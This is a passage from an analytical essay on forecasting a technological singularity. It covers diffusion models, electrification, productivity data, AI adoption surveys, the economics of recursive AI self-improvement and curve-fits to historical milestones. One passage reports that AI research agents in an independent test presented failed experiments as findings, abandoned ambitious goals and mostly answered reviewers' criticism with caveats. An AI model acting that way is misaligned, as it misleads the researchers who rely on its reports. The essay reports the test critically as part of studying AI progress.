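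Yudkowsky's record is mixed too. He expected some new method to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, and Alexander argues that nothing on that scale had happened by early 2026. The nearest thing was reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. Alexander thinks they were too small a change to count. But they use extra computation after training, which Cotra's model didn't measure, so they are a modest example of what Yudkowsky had in mind. If current expectations of AI are anywhere near correct, he was also right that Cotra's median was too late.

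That condition matters because the threshold itself remains untested. With Epoch AI's growth rates, the later version of Cotra's model gives a date of 2030 for AI that matches human abilities in general. Alexander notes that this fits current opinion, but agreement with other forecasts is not evidence that the model's estimate of the required computation is right. If that estimate is too low by a factor of 10,000, growth of 10.7-fold a year would make up the difference in about four years. This would take about six years if spending grew only as fast as the world economy, and about 14 if algorithmic progress also fell to the 30% a year that Cotra expected.

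## Why growth in capacity is not growth in use

The thresholds in hardware forecasts, including Cotra's, measure how much computing someone could buy. For a technological singularity to change the world, people or organizations would also have to use that computing and gain something from it. Forecasters of ordinary technologies treat use as a separate thing to predict. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* distinguishes a technology's rate of diffusion, or how quickly it spreads among possible users, from its performance, which is all that a chart of Moore's law covers.

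In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) writes that *How Many Singularities Are Near and How Will They Disrupt Human History?* (Magee and Devezas, 2011) studies profound changes in society, some driven by technology and others simply by people. He says it covers shorter timescales than his own history of complexity, which begins with the Big Bang, and supports his conclusion that complexity will decline and that no singularity is approaching. Upheavals in society are closer to what most writers mean by a singularity than transistor counts are. To date such an upheaval, a forecaster needs to know how long people take to adopt a technology and how much it changes what they can do, which chip records don't show.

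### How a technology spreads

John Fisher and Robert Pry, two researchers at General Electric, published the standard model of one technology replacing another in 1971. Their examples included margarine replacing butter and detergents replacing soap. If f is the new technology's share of the market, the model says that the share grows each year by

f′ = kf(1 − f)

where k sets the speed. New adoption depends on f because existing users show everyone else that the technology works, and on 1 − f because only people who haven't switched can still do so. This is the logistic curve again, with a ceiling of 100%. It can also take the form

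ln(f/(1 − f)) = k(t − t₀)

where t₀ is the date at which half the market has switched. The right-hand side is a straight line, so a forecaster who plots f/(1 − f) on semi-log paper can extend the line with a ruler, much as Moore did with components.

Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/k years. If that takes 20 years, k is 0.22, and the technology needs 11 years to grow from 1% to 10% but only 10 more to reach 50%. Early measurements can be useful. If one survey puts the share at 1% and another puts it at 2% two years later, the model predicts that the technology will reach 50% 11 years after the second survey. If the true share at the second survey was 1.8%, the prediction should have been 13 years.

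The model works best when the new product does the same job as the old one, because 100% adoption then has a clear meaning. Its meaning is less clear for computing, since people keep finding new uses for computers. A count of users also leaves out how much each person uses the technology. The world's storage, for example, kept growing after the number of devices per person had levelled off.

### Electric motors in factories

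The best-known case of slow diffusion comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. A dynamo is a machine that generates electricity. David's *Computer and Dynamo* calls dynamos and computers "general purpose engines", meaning that whole ways of running an economy form around them.

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet at the turn of the century only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to David's figures, which *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats. Factories didn't get half of their power from electric motors until about 1920. If the share was 5% in 1900 and 50% in 1920, then under the Fisher–Pry model it would have taken 30 years to rise from 10% to 90%, from about 1905 to 1935.

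Even the factories that had electricity gained little from it at first. In the older steam-powered factories, according to History News Network, a single huge engine drove the whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the factory on several floors around the engine. Machines had to stand where the drive shafts could reach them, regardless of the order of the work. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts.

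The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. Workers could then stop one machine without stopping the others, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, on one floor of a lighter building. But this usually required a new factory, and owners whose old factories still worked had little reason to build one. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth in American manufacturing sped up markedly after the First World War. They attribute this to the new kind of factory, which needed less fixed capital and let workers produce more in a wide range of industries.

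Someone in 1900 with perfect records of twenty years of progress in generators and motors could still have seen almost no effect on business. Those records would not have shown that the effect was another twenty years away, because the delay depended on how quickly owners replaced their buildings.

Computers may spread faster than this, because a company can often install new software on machines it already owns, whereas a new factory takes years to build. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a follow-up to David's papers, offers further evidence against sceptics who thought that electrification and computerization had little in common. The relevant similarity is that people benefit from reorganizing their work around both technologies, which takes time however cheap the equipment gets. But applying electrification's forty-year delay to another technology would be a mistake, since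 a single case provides very little evidence of how much such delays vary.

### The productivity paradox

David was trying to explain why productivity, the amount that an economy produces from its labour and capital, was growing slowly in his own time even though computers were improving enormously. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an interactive guide to David's article, recounts how this puzzle got its name from the economist Robert Solow's joke that people could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

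Part of the answer may lie in how statisticians measure productivity. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units of output a year. The firm takes ten of them off production to redesign its work around computers, and output drops to 90. Official figures show a 10% fall in productivity because they mostly leave out the value of the new way of working. After the redesign, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. The figures now show a 33% rise from the low point, although the firm has improved by 20%. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting level, roughly like the letter J.

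The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology just because the statistics show no benefit yet. But it can also be used to excuse a technology that will never do much good, because at the bottom of the dip it looks the same as one that will. To tell them apart, one would have to check whether firms are spending heavily on reorganization, and then wait to see whether the benefits appear.

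In the case of computers, productivity growth did rise. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s and by nearly 3% a year until about 2004, then fell back to roughly its earlier pace. The faster years left output per hour about 12% higher than the old trend would have. This supports David, who had expected the benefits to arrive late, but the gain was small for a technology that had improved many thousandfold.

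If people are merely slow to reorganize around today's computing, its effects will come later, and a forecaster only has to add a delay. But if each increase in computing brings less benefit than the last, adding a delay won't correct the forecast.

### How much slow adoption delays the date

Suppose that performance doubles every two years, and that the threshold is reached when every potential user has a machine with 1,000 times today's performance. If everybody always had the latest machines, that would happen in 20 years.

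Now suppose that adoption follows the Fisher–Pry curve, reaches 50% in year 15 and takes 20 years to go from 10% to 90%. Total use is performance multiplied by the share of people who have adopted:

use = 2^(t/2) ÷ (1 + e^(−0.22(t − 15)))

In year 20 the share is 75% and performance is 1,024 times today's, so total use is 768. It reaches 1,000 about eight months later. The table adds two slower cases, the second modelled on the electrification of factories.

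| Adoption reaches 50% in | Time from 10% to 90% | Total use reaches the threshold in | Share of users who have adopted by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate adoption | None | Year 20 | 100% |
| Year 15 | 20 years | Year 21 | 78% |
| Year 30 | 20 years | Year 24 | 22% |
| Year 40 | 30 years | Year 26 | 12% |

Even adoption as slow as that of factory motors delays the date by only about six years, because performance keeps doubling in the meantime. If half the users have not yet adopted the technology, one more doubling makes up for them in two years. If nine tenths have not, it takes 3.3 doublings, or under seven years. Likewise, if people only ever used a tenth of their computing power, the date would be delayed once, by under seven years, and growth would continue as before. Slow adoption is a weak objection to a forecast like Kurzweil's, whose price-performance dates can move by decades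 when the doubling time changes.

The multiplication assumes that a few people with very powerful machines count as much as many people with weaker ones. In the slowest case, total use reaches the threshold while 88% of potential users still have nothing. That would be fine for some purposes, such as designing a new drug, where the laboratory needs one good computer and the patients don't need any. But if the singularity is supposed to transform everyone's daily life, each person must have the technology, however powerful other people's machines are. On the 20-year curve, adoption reaches 90% in year 25 and 99% in year 36. At the speed of factory electrification, it reaches those levels in years 55 and 71.

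Slow adoption could also slow the trend itself, because chip makers need growing sales to pay for new factories. If weak sales lengthened the doubling time from two years to three, the date would be ten years later. This delay would be longer than any in the table, and it would add to them.

### Diminishing returns

A computer with 1,000 times the power is hardly ever 1,000 times as useful, although all of this assumes that it is. Weather forecasting is a good example because the computing needed for an improvement is easy to calculate. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes. Halving the boxes' length, width and height gives eight times as many boxes, and the model must also take time steps half as long to stay accurate, so it needs 16 times as much computing. The model's resolution therefore grows only as the fourth root of computing power. The forecasts probably improve even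 more slowly.

If the benefit grows as capacity to the power β, its doubling time is the doubling time of capacity divided by β. If capacity doubles every two years, the wait for 1,000 times the benefit is as follows.

| β | Capacity needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ times today's | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10⁶ | 40 |
| 0.3 | 10¹⁰ | 66 |
| 0.25, as for detail in weather models | 10¹² | 80 |
| 0.1 | 10³⁰ | 199 |

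With β at 0.3, the date moves from year 20 to year 66. Even adoption as slow as that of factory motors would then add less than three months, because 98% of users would have adopted the technology by that point. Diminishing returns delay the date far more than slow adoption does, because they lengthen every doubling, while incomplete adoption adds only a limited number of doublings.

β is hard to estimate, but for the economy as a whole, 0.3 seems high. Between 1973 and 2004, output per hour in American business grew by a factor of about 1.8. If the computing a dollar could buy doubled every two years, it grew by a factor of more than 40,000 over the same period. Even if computers caused all of the productivity growth, β would be about 0.05, and a thousandfold gain would take more than 350 years. This comparison is crude, because much of what an economy produces, such as haircuts, makes little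 use of computers, and official figures miss some of what people gain from better products. But these effects would have to be enormous to bring β anywhere near 1.

The answer also depends on the unit of benefit. Measured in rating points, the nearly straight rise of chess ratings is a very poor return on exponentially growing computing power. The rating scale is logarithmic, however, and a lead of 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 points, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by a factor of 1.4 per doubling, so they grow as the square root of computing power. The same games therefore show a modest fixed gain from each doubling when measured in points, or a steady exponential improvement when measured in odds, and the hardware trend does not determine which measure matters for a singularity.

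Returns can also increase for a while. A speech recognition program that takes ten minutes to process one minute of talk is useless for conversation, but one that keeps up with the speaker is very valuable. Kurzweil may have such jumps in mind when he expects smooth growth to transform the world at some point, and they are a fair objection to assuming a small, constant β.

### Missing complements

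Computing power is usually only one of the things a job requires. Suppose an engineering project takes 100 hours, of which 90 are calculations that a faster computer can speed up. The other ten go on meetings, tests of physical parts and waiting for permits. With 1,000 times as much computing, the calculations take about five minutes, but the project still takes just over ten hours. If s is the share of the work that computing can't speed up and P is the improvement in computing, then

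overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/P)

| Work that computing can't speed up | Speed-up with 1,000 times the computing | Speed-up with unlimited computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times | 1,000 times |

The same arithmetic limits a program when part of it has to run in sequence, but here it applies to a whole organization. Diminishing returns would only delay the thousandfold gain, whereas if more than 0.1% of the work stays as it was, the gain never arrives, however long Moore's law lasts.

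The work itself can also change. Factory owners had to get rid of the drive shafts and multi-storey buildings of the steam age before they could get the full benefit of electric motors. Engineers can replace some physical tests with simulations, and economists call the ease of such replacements the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that people reorganize the project so that the work other than calculation halves every five years, starting from ten hours in every hundred. The overall speed-up then reaches 1,000 after 33 years. Making chips improve twice as fast would bring that date forward by less than a month, because by then the calculations take almost no time. A forecaster in this position should study how quickly organizations change, because better data on chips would barely improve the forecast.

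Some of the missing complements are scarcer than permits or buildings. A medical researcher with unlimited computing still has to wait several years to find out whether a treatment keeps patients alive for several years. The strongest objection to treating capacity as use is therefore that people may lack the other things they need to benefit from it, even if they buy new technology quickly. The objection would be much weaker if machines could supply the complements themselves, by running the meetings and building and testing the parts. But that would be a change in what machines can do, and the growth of computing power doesn't show when it will happen.

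## How fast AI is being adopted, and whether a singularity needs adoption

ChatGPT spread much faster than factory motors or personal computers did. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, about a tenth of the world's population. That was less than three years after ChatGPT's launch and twice as many users as in February. But a weekly user may be someone who asks for one recipe or a programmer who works with it all day, so the figure is a poor guide to how much work people do with AI.

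Other surveys measure whether people have access to AI, use it regularly, or produce different work because of it. The results vary widely, so people on both sides of the argument about adoption can find a figure that supports their view.

### Access, use and output

In a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three American surveys from the end of 2025.

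| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers whose employer has adopted AI | 78% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers who use it daily | 12% |
| Firms that use AI | 18% |

The last figure comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Until October 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and since November it has asked about any business function. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the reported share of firms using AI jumped from about 10% to 17% when the question changed. The jump came from firms reporting uses that the old question left out, such as marketing or accounting, so joining the two series would overstate how fast adoption grew.

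Growth has been slow under the new question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, and at 37% among firms with 250 or more employees. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives a figure of 19.8% for early May and reports no significant rise among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

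These figures are too imprecise to extrapolate. If the share was 18% at the end of 2025 and 19.8% in early May, the Fisher–Pry curve, which models one technology replacing another, reaches 50% in 2030. Changing the first figure to 17% moves that date to late 2028, and changing it to 19% moves it to 2035.

It is also unclear why 78% of workers have an employer that uses AI when only 18% of firms use it. Large firms employ most workers and adopt AI more often, which Allen thinks explains a considerable share of the gap. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses Census data from the same winter, finds that weighting firms by employment raises the figure only from 18% to 32%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in who answered the surveys and how they understood the question. Executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI, while Census respondents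 may leave out trivial uses.

Surveys of enthusiasts show even higher adoption. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners who had attended the bank's training programme. Of these, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

Fewer firms can point to a financial benefit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a report on a McKinsey survey, found that 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on their organization's operating profit stayed at 37%, although 80% said it had made them personally more productive. These figures are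 all self-reported. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (@IT, 2026), a Japanese report on a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, says that 69% of firms used AI and 89% had seen no effect on productivity in three years.

### More code, few more products

The best evidence on output comes from software, where researchers can count what people produce instead of asking them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

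| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The increase shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Getting people to use the software is a further obstacle. Demirer and colleagues examined four online app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

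They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is only 0.25, so neither can easily replace the other. If the two initially contribute equally to one stage of the work, an unlimited supply of AI output would raise what that stage produces by only 26%, unless people also put in more effort.

The study is limited because it leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may help most, and because developers chose for themselves when to adopt the tools. The elasticity could also rise if AI systems learned to review code reliably. But software is probably where AI is most advanced, so it's hard to argue that other industries have already got further.

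### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, even if AI keeps improving, because it depends on how fast people learn, firms reorganize and regulators gain confidence.

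They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had noticed the problem first. A more capable program might avoid this mistake, but a hospital would still have to try it on patients to find out.

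The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals such as doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots without waiting for approval. Some of the early workplace surveys that Allen cites also found employees using AI without their managers' knowledge. This is a good reply about access to AI but a weaker one about output, since McKinsey's respondents mostly see no effect on profits, even though they say AI makes them more productive.

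A more ambitious reply is that AI could do the adopting itself. Electric motors couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI agent able to read a company's files, join its meetings and learn its habits would fit in like a new employee, so the company would not need to reorganize. As a small sign of this, nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. Still, this reply depends on AI systems that can learn a whole job and are reliable enough for firms to trust them with it.

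The third reply is compatible with everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and factories. AI research takes place in a few companies whose employees are eager to use the newest models, already have the computers and don't need a regulator's approval. If AI could do that research, its capabilities might increase enormously while everyone else was still adopting older models.

### How the loop would work

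Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break this feedback into steps:

1. Researchers and AI agents find better algorithms.
2. The laboratory combines these algorithms with chips and data to train a more capable model.
3. The new model joins the research, which increases the total research effort.
4. The extra effort leads to further improvements in the algorithms, although these are usually harder to find than the last ones.

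The list doesn't include customers, so the diffusion objection doesn't seem to apply. But the loop needs several things that a clever model can't provide by reasoning alone.

Testing most ideas in AI research requires training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and 10% into the final training of its products. If a laboratory gets ten times as many automated researchers but no more chips, each can run a tenth as many experiments. The automated researchers also need chips to run on. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which leaves less for other work unless the total grows.

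Better planning could make experiments more informative, and small experiments can sometimes replace large ones, but whether this would be enough is an open question. An attempt to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing in AI development was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom made the attempt.

More chips require factories, electricity and sites for data centres. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chips also require money, which is why adoption still matters. The laboratories' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still fund much of their spending. Investors can fund the loop ahead of demand for a few years because they expect customers later. If those customers don't come, the laboratories will have to continue with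 roughly the chips they have.

The loop can run for a while without wide adoption, and it could run for a long time if better algorithms alone could sustain it.

### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues work out when the loop would speed up without growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and A′ its gain per year. The growth rate A′/A rises only if a 1% increase in A raises A′ by more than 1%. This is the condition φ > 1 in the growth rule X′ = gX^φ, so if it held permanently, A would become infinite at a finite date.

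In most industries φ is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. In AI, however, better algorithms also produce better AI researchers, which gives A a second way to raise A′. When both are included, the condition becomes

return to research × r × c > 1

Here the return to research is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% growth in research effort, r is how much research effort increases when models become more capable, and c is how much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

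The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on Ho and colleagues' scale. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so the return to research is 1. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index, so c is 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if r is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

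The best available figure for r comes from a survey of engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

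At 9% per point, the product of the three terms is 0.56, so the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Each improvement leads to a further 0.56 of an improvement, which leads to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of 2.3 including the original. If these values stayed constant, progress would eventually be 2.3 times as fast as without the feedback, but it would slow down if the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar number, a "reproduction number" like those for infectious diseases. It points out that AI progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and that the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

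The gap between 9% and 15% is less reassuring than it looks, because the threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate but use only one. The table shows the threshold for each estimate, still assuming that research effort grows threefold a year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Increase in research effort needed per index point |
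|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (the estimate they use) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But technical workers surveyed by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated their own productivity gains at only 1.4 to 2 times. Over 16 points that is 2–4% per point, which is below every threshold in the table. So the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but I would not call 15% a well-established threshold.

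Even if a loop is above the threshold, that alone doesn't determine the date of a singularity, which also depends on the value of φ. If algorithmic efficiency starts out tripling every year, the formula becomes infinite after nine years when φ is 1.1 and in less than two when φ is 1.5.

φ could also fall again on the way. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI agents are only good at improving one of them. Even if they reduce its cost to nothing, the whole becomes just twice as efficient. Some algorithms may also work only at large scale, in which case inventing better ones achieves little until the laboratory has more chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider temporary spurts of growth likely. But r has probably been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

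### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Most of the evidence that the loop is getting stronger comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude's choices with human researchers' choices at decision points in AI research. Its 2025 models chose better half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 chose better 64% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites a public test in which AI systems try to reproduce published research results. They went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to nearly reaching the test's ceiling fifteen months later.

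Lines of code are the weakest of these measures. Among the GitHub developers, 17 times as many lines came with only 1.3 times as many releases. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the same problem at Anthropic, where staff now struggle to review all the code Claude writes.

According to the R&D Automation Index that Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. The company also reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress. This is consistent with the index, because if 26% of the work took no time and the rest went on as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require automating half of the work. But Claude's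 share rose quickly, and if it continues to do so, a twofold acceleration may come soon.

Productivity surveys deserve particular suspicion. In a 2025 randomized trial, experienced programmers took longer to finish their work with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. But METR also criticized the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the broader complaint that outsiders depend almost entirely on what AI companies choose to release.

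*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few independent tests. The team gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so that the answers would not be on the internet. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

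The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had AI reviewers check their drafts dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human authors later pointed out, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

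Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument the result supports, were on the team. However, the agents' failure to spend their budget or act on criticism doesn't depend on the graders' opinions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may well do better.

Their test requires more of AI than the loop does, because people could keep choosing the questions while agents do the engineering. In that case human judgement would limit the pace, much as code review does now. How much this matters depends on how much of a researcher's work is judgement, which nobody has measured well.

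If agents do acquire that judgement, the first effects might still be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up most where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and they think a self-sustaining acceleration could happen there without a similar one in the wider economy. A laboratory could then have superhuman programs for designing algorithms while hospitals were still testing their sepsis software. Those programs would be too specialized to count as Good's ultraintelligent machine. A singularity defined as a transformation of everyday life would also require adoption in places such as hospitals.

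## Dating by fitting curves to historical milestones

Some forecasters try to measure change directly instead of inferring it from computing power. They list the most important events in the history of the universe, life and civilization, calculate the number of years between consecutive events, and extend the pattern. About two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first cells with a nucleus, but only fourteen between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. If the intervals keep shrinking in the same way, they will reach zero on some date, which forecasters can call the singularity.

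This method needs no estimate of the brain's computing power and no theory of how technology spreads. But major events, unlike transistors, can't be counted objectively, so the resulting date depends on who chose the events.

### Turning history into a list

The fourteen-year interval comes from Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil says the line does not depend on his choice of events. To show this, he redrew the chart using fifteen lists of events from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

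Another of his charts uses a list by Modis, the physicist whose S-curves for chips and internet use levelled off too early. Modis collected 302 events from fifteen timelines and grouped those with similar dates into 28 clusters, which he calls canonical milestones. The first is the Big Bang, and the table shows some of the others.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
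| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million |
| The wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 |
| Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 |
| Structure of DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | unknown |

Modis wanted to measure how much change each milestone brought, which he also calls an increase in complexity. He reasoned that a milestone is more important if it brings more change, or if more time passes before the next one:

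importance = change × time to the next milestone

Modis then assumed that all the milestones are about equally important, which makes the change each one brought proportional to 1 divided by the interval. By this rule, the milestone that includes DNA and the transistor brought seven times as much change as the Renaissance and about 13 million times as much as the first multicellular life. But he measured only dates, so his "complexity" is just the reciprocal of the interval, and it means something more only if the milestones are equally important.

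### Two lists, nearly the same date

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil had used, which leaves out the Big Bang, and converted each interval into a rate, in milestones per year. He found that one formula fits all of it:

rate = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

The formula gives a rate of about one milestone per century at 200 years before 2029, one per millennium at 2,000 years before, and one per billion years at two billion years before. The formula is a hyperbola, so the rate becomes infinite in 2029. It fits the milestones with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential. But Korotayev points out that a few pages after the milestone charts, Kurzweil prints the hyperbola y = 1/x to explain a mathematical singularity, apparently without noticing that his own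 milestones follow the same kind of curve.

Korotayev then repeated the fit with a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled separately. It has 20 milestones, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. The formula was almost the same, 1.886 ÷ (2027 − year), and R² was again 0.999.

These close fits are very weak evidence for a date in the late 2020s. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2129 would change its distance from the invention of agriculture, 11,000 years ago, by less than 1%, and its distance from anything older by even less. So the older milestones can't be used to distinguish between the two dates, and only eight of the 27 that Korotayev used are less than 5,000 years old. R² can also be high despite large errors when the rates span eight orders of magnitude. For example, the interval between the first stone tools and the emergence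 of Homo sapiens is over 50% longer than the formula predicts, yet R² is still 0.999.

The date also depends on the fitting method. Panov had already calculated a singularity date of 2004 from his own list by another method.

### Why Korotayev expects slower change

Korotayev thinks acceleration has to give way to slower change around 2029, rather than anything becoming infinite, and that the slowdown has already started. His main reason is that world population once followed the same kind of hyperbola, which becomes infinite in about 2027, but left it in the early 1970s. He sees no reason for milestones to behave differently.

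In his view, population growth and milestones reinforce each other, because more people have more ideas and better technology supports more people. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between successive Panov milestones, while the intervals between milestones shrank by about the same factor. This makes the number of milestones per year roughly proportional to population. If population growth slows and population falls behind the hyperbola, the number of milestones per year should fall behind it too.

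This is a sensible explanation for the last few thousand years, but there were no inventors during most of the four billion years that the formula also fits. The explanation also counts only human inventors. If AI systems could do research, the number of researchers could grow much faster than the population, so Korotayev's slowdown depends on this not happening.

Even if Korotayev is right about the slowdown, 2029 is a poor estimate of when it starts. Growth has to leave a hyperbolic curve before the date when the curve reaches infinity, but it can do so at any earlier time. Population left its curve about fifty years before that curve's date. Korotayev mentions that Sergey Grinchenko calculated in 2001 that the singularity had been in 1981 and that development had been slowing down since.

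### Waiting for the next milestone

Modis also expects slower change, and he made testable forecasts. He fitted an exponential and a bell-shaped curve, which describes the yearly gains in logistic growth, to the amount of change at each milestone. He plotted both against milestone number instead of calendar year. On his exponential, change slightly more than doubles with each milestone, so each interval is a little under half the one before. Infinitely many such intervals fit into a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's argument about AI researchers, so the exponential reaches a singularity in about 2022.

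The table gives the dates he calculated for the next five milestones, along with those that follow from Korotayev's hyperbola if the last milestone was in 1995.

| Milestone | Exponential | Korotayev's hyperbola | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2012 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2020 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2024 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2027 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2028 | 2515 |

Twenty years after he first published the list, Modis reported that there had been many smaller milestones since the 1990s but none comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He concluded that the exponential had failed and that complexity was at its peak.

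This is fairly good evidence against the exponential, because five events as important as the industrial revolution between 2009 and 2021 would have been hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence for the logistic curve, which had not predicted any milestone before 2033. In both cases, Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone. When someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list, he doubted that anyone would remember it in a thousand years. He is probably right about Facebook, but he has no rule that another person could apply to the next candidate.

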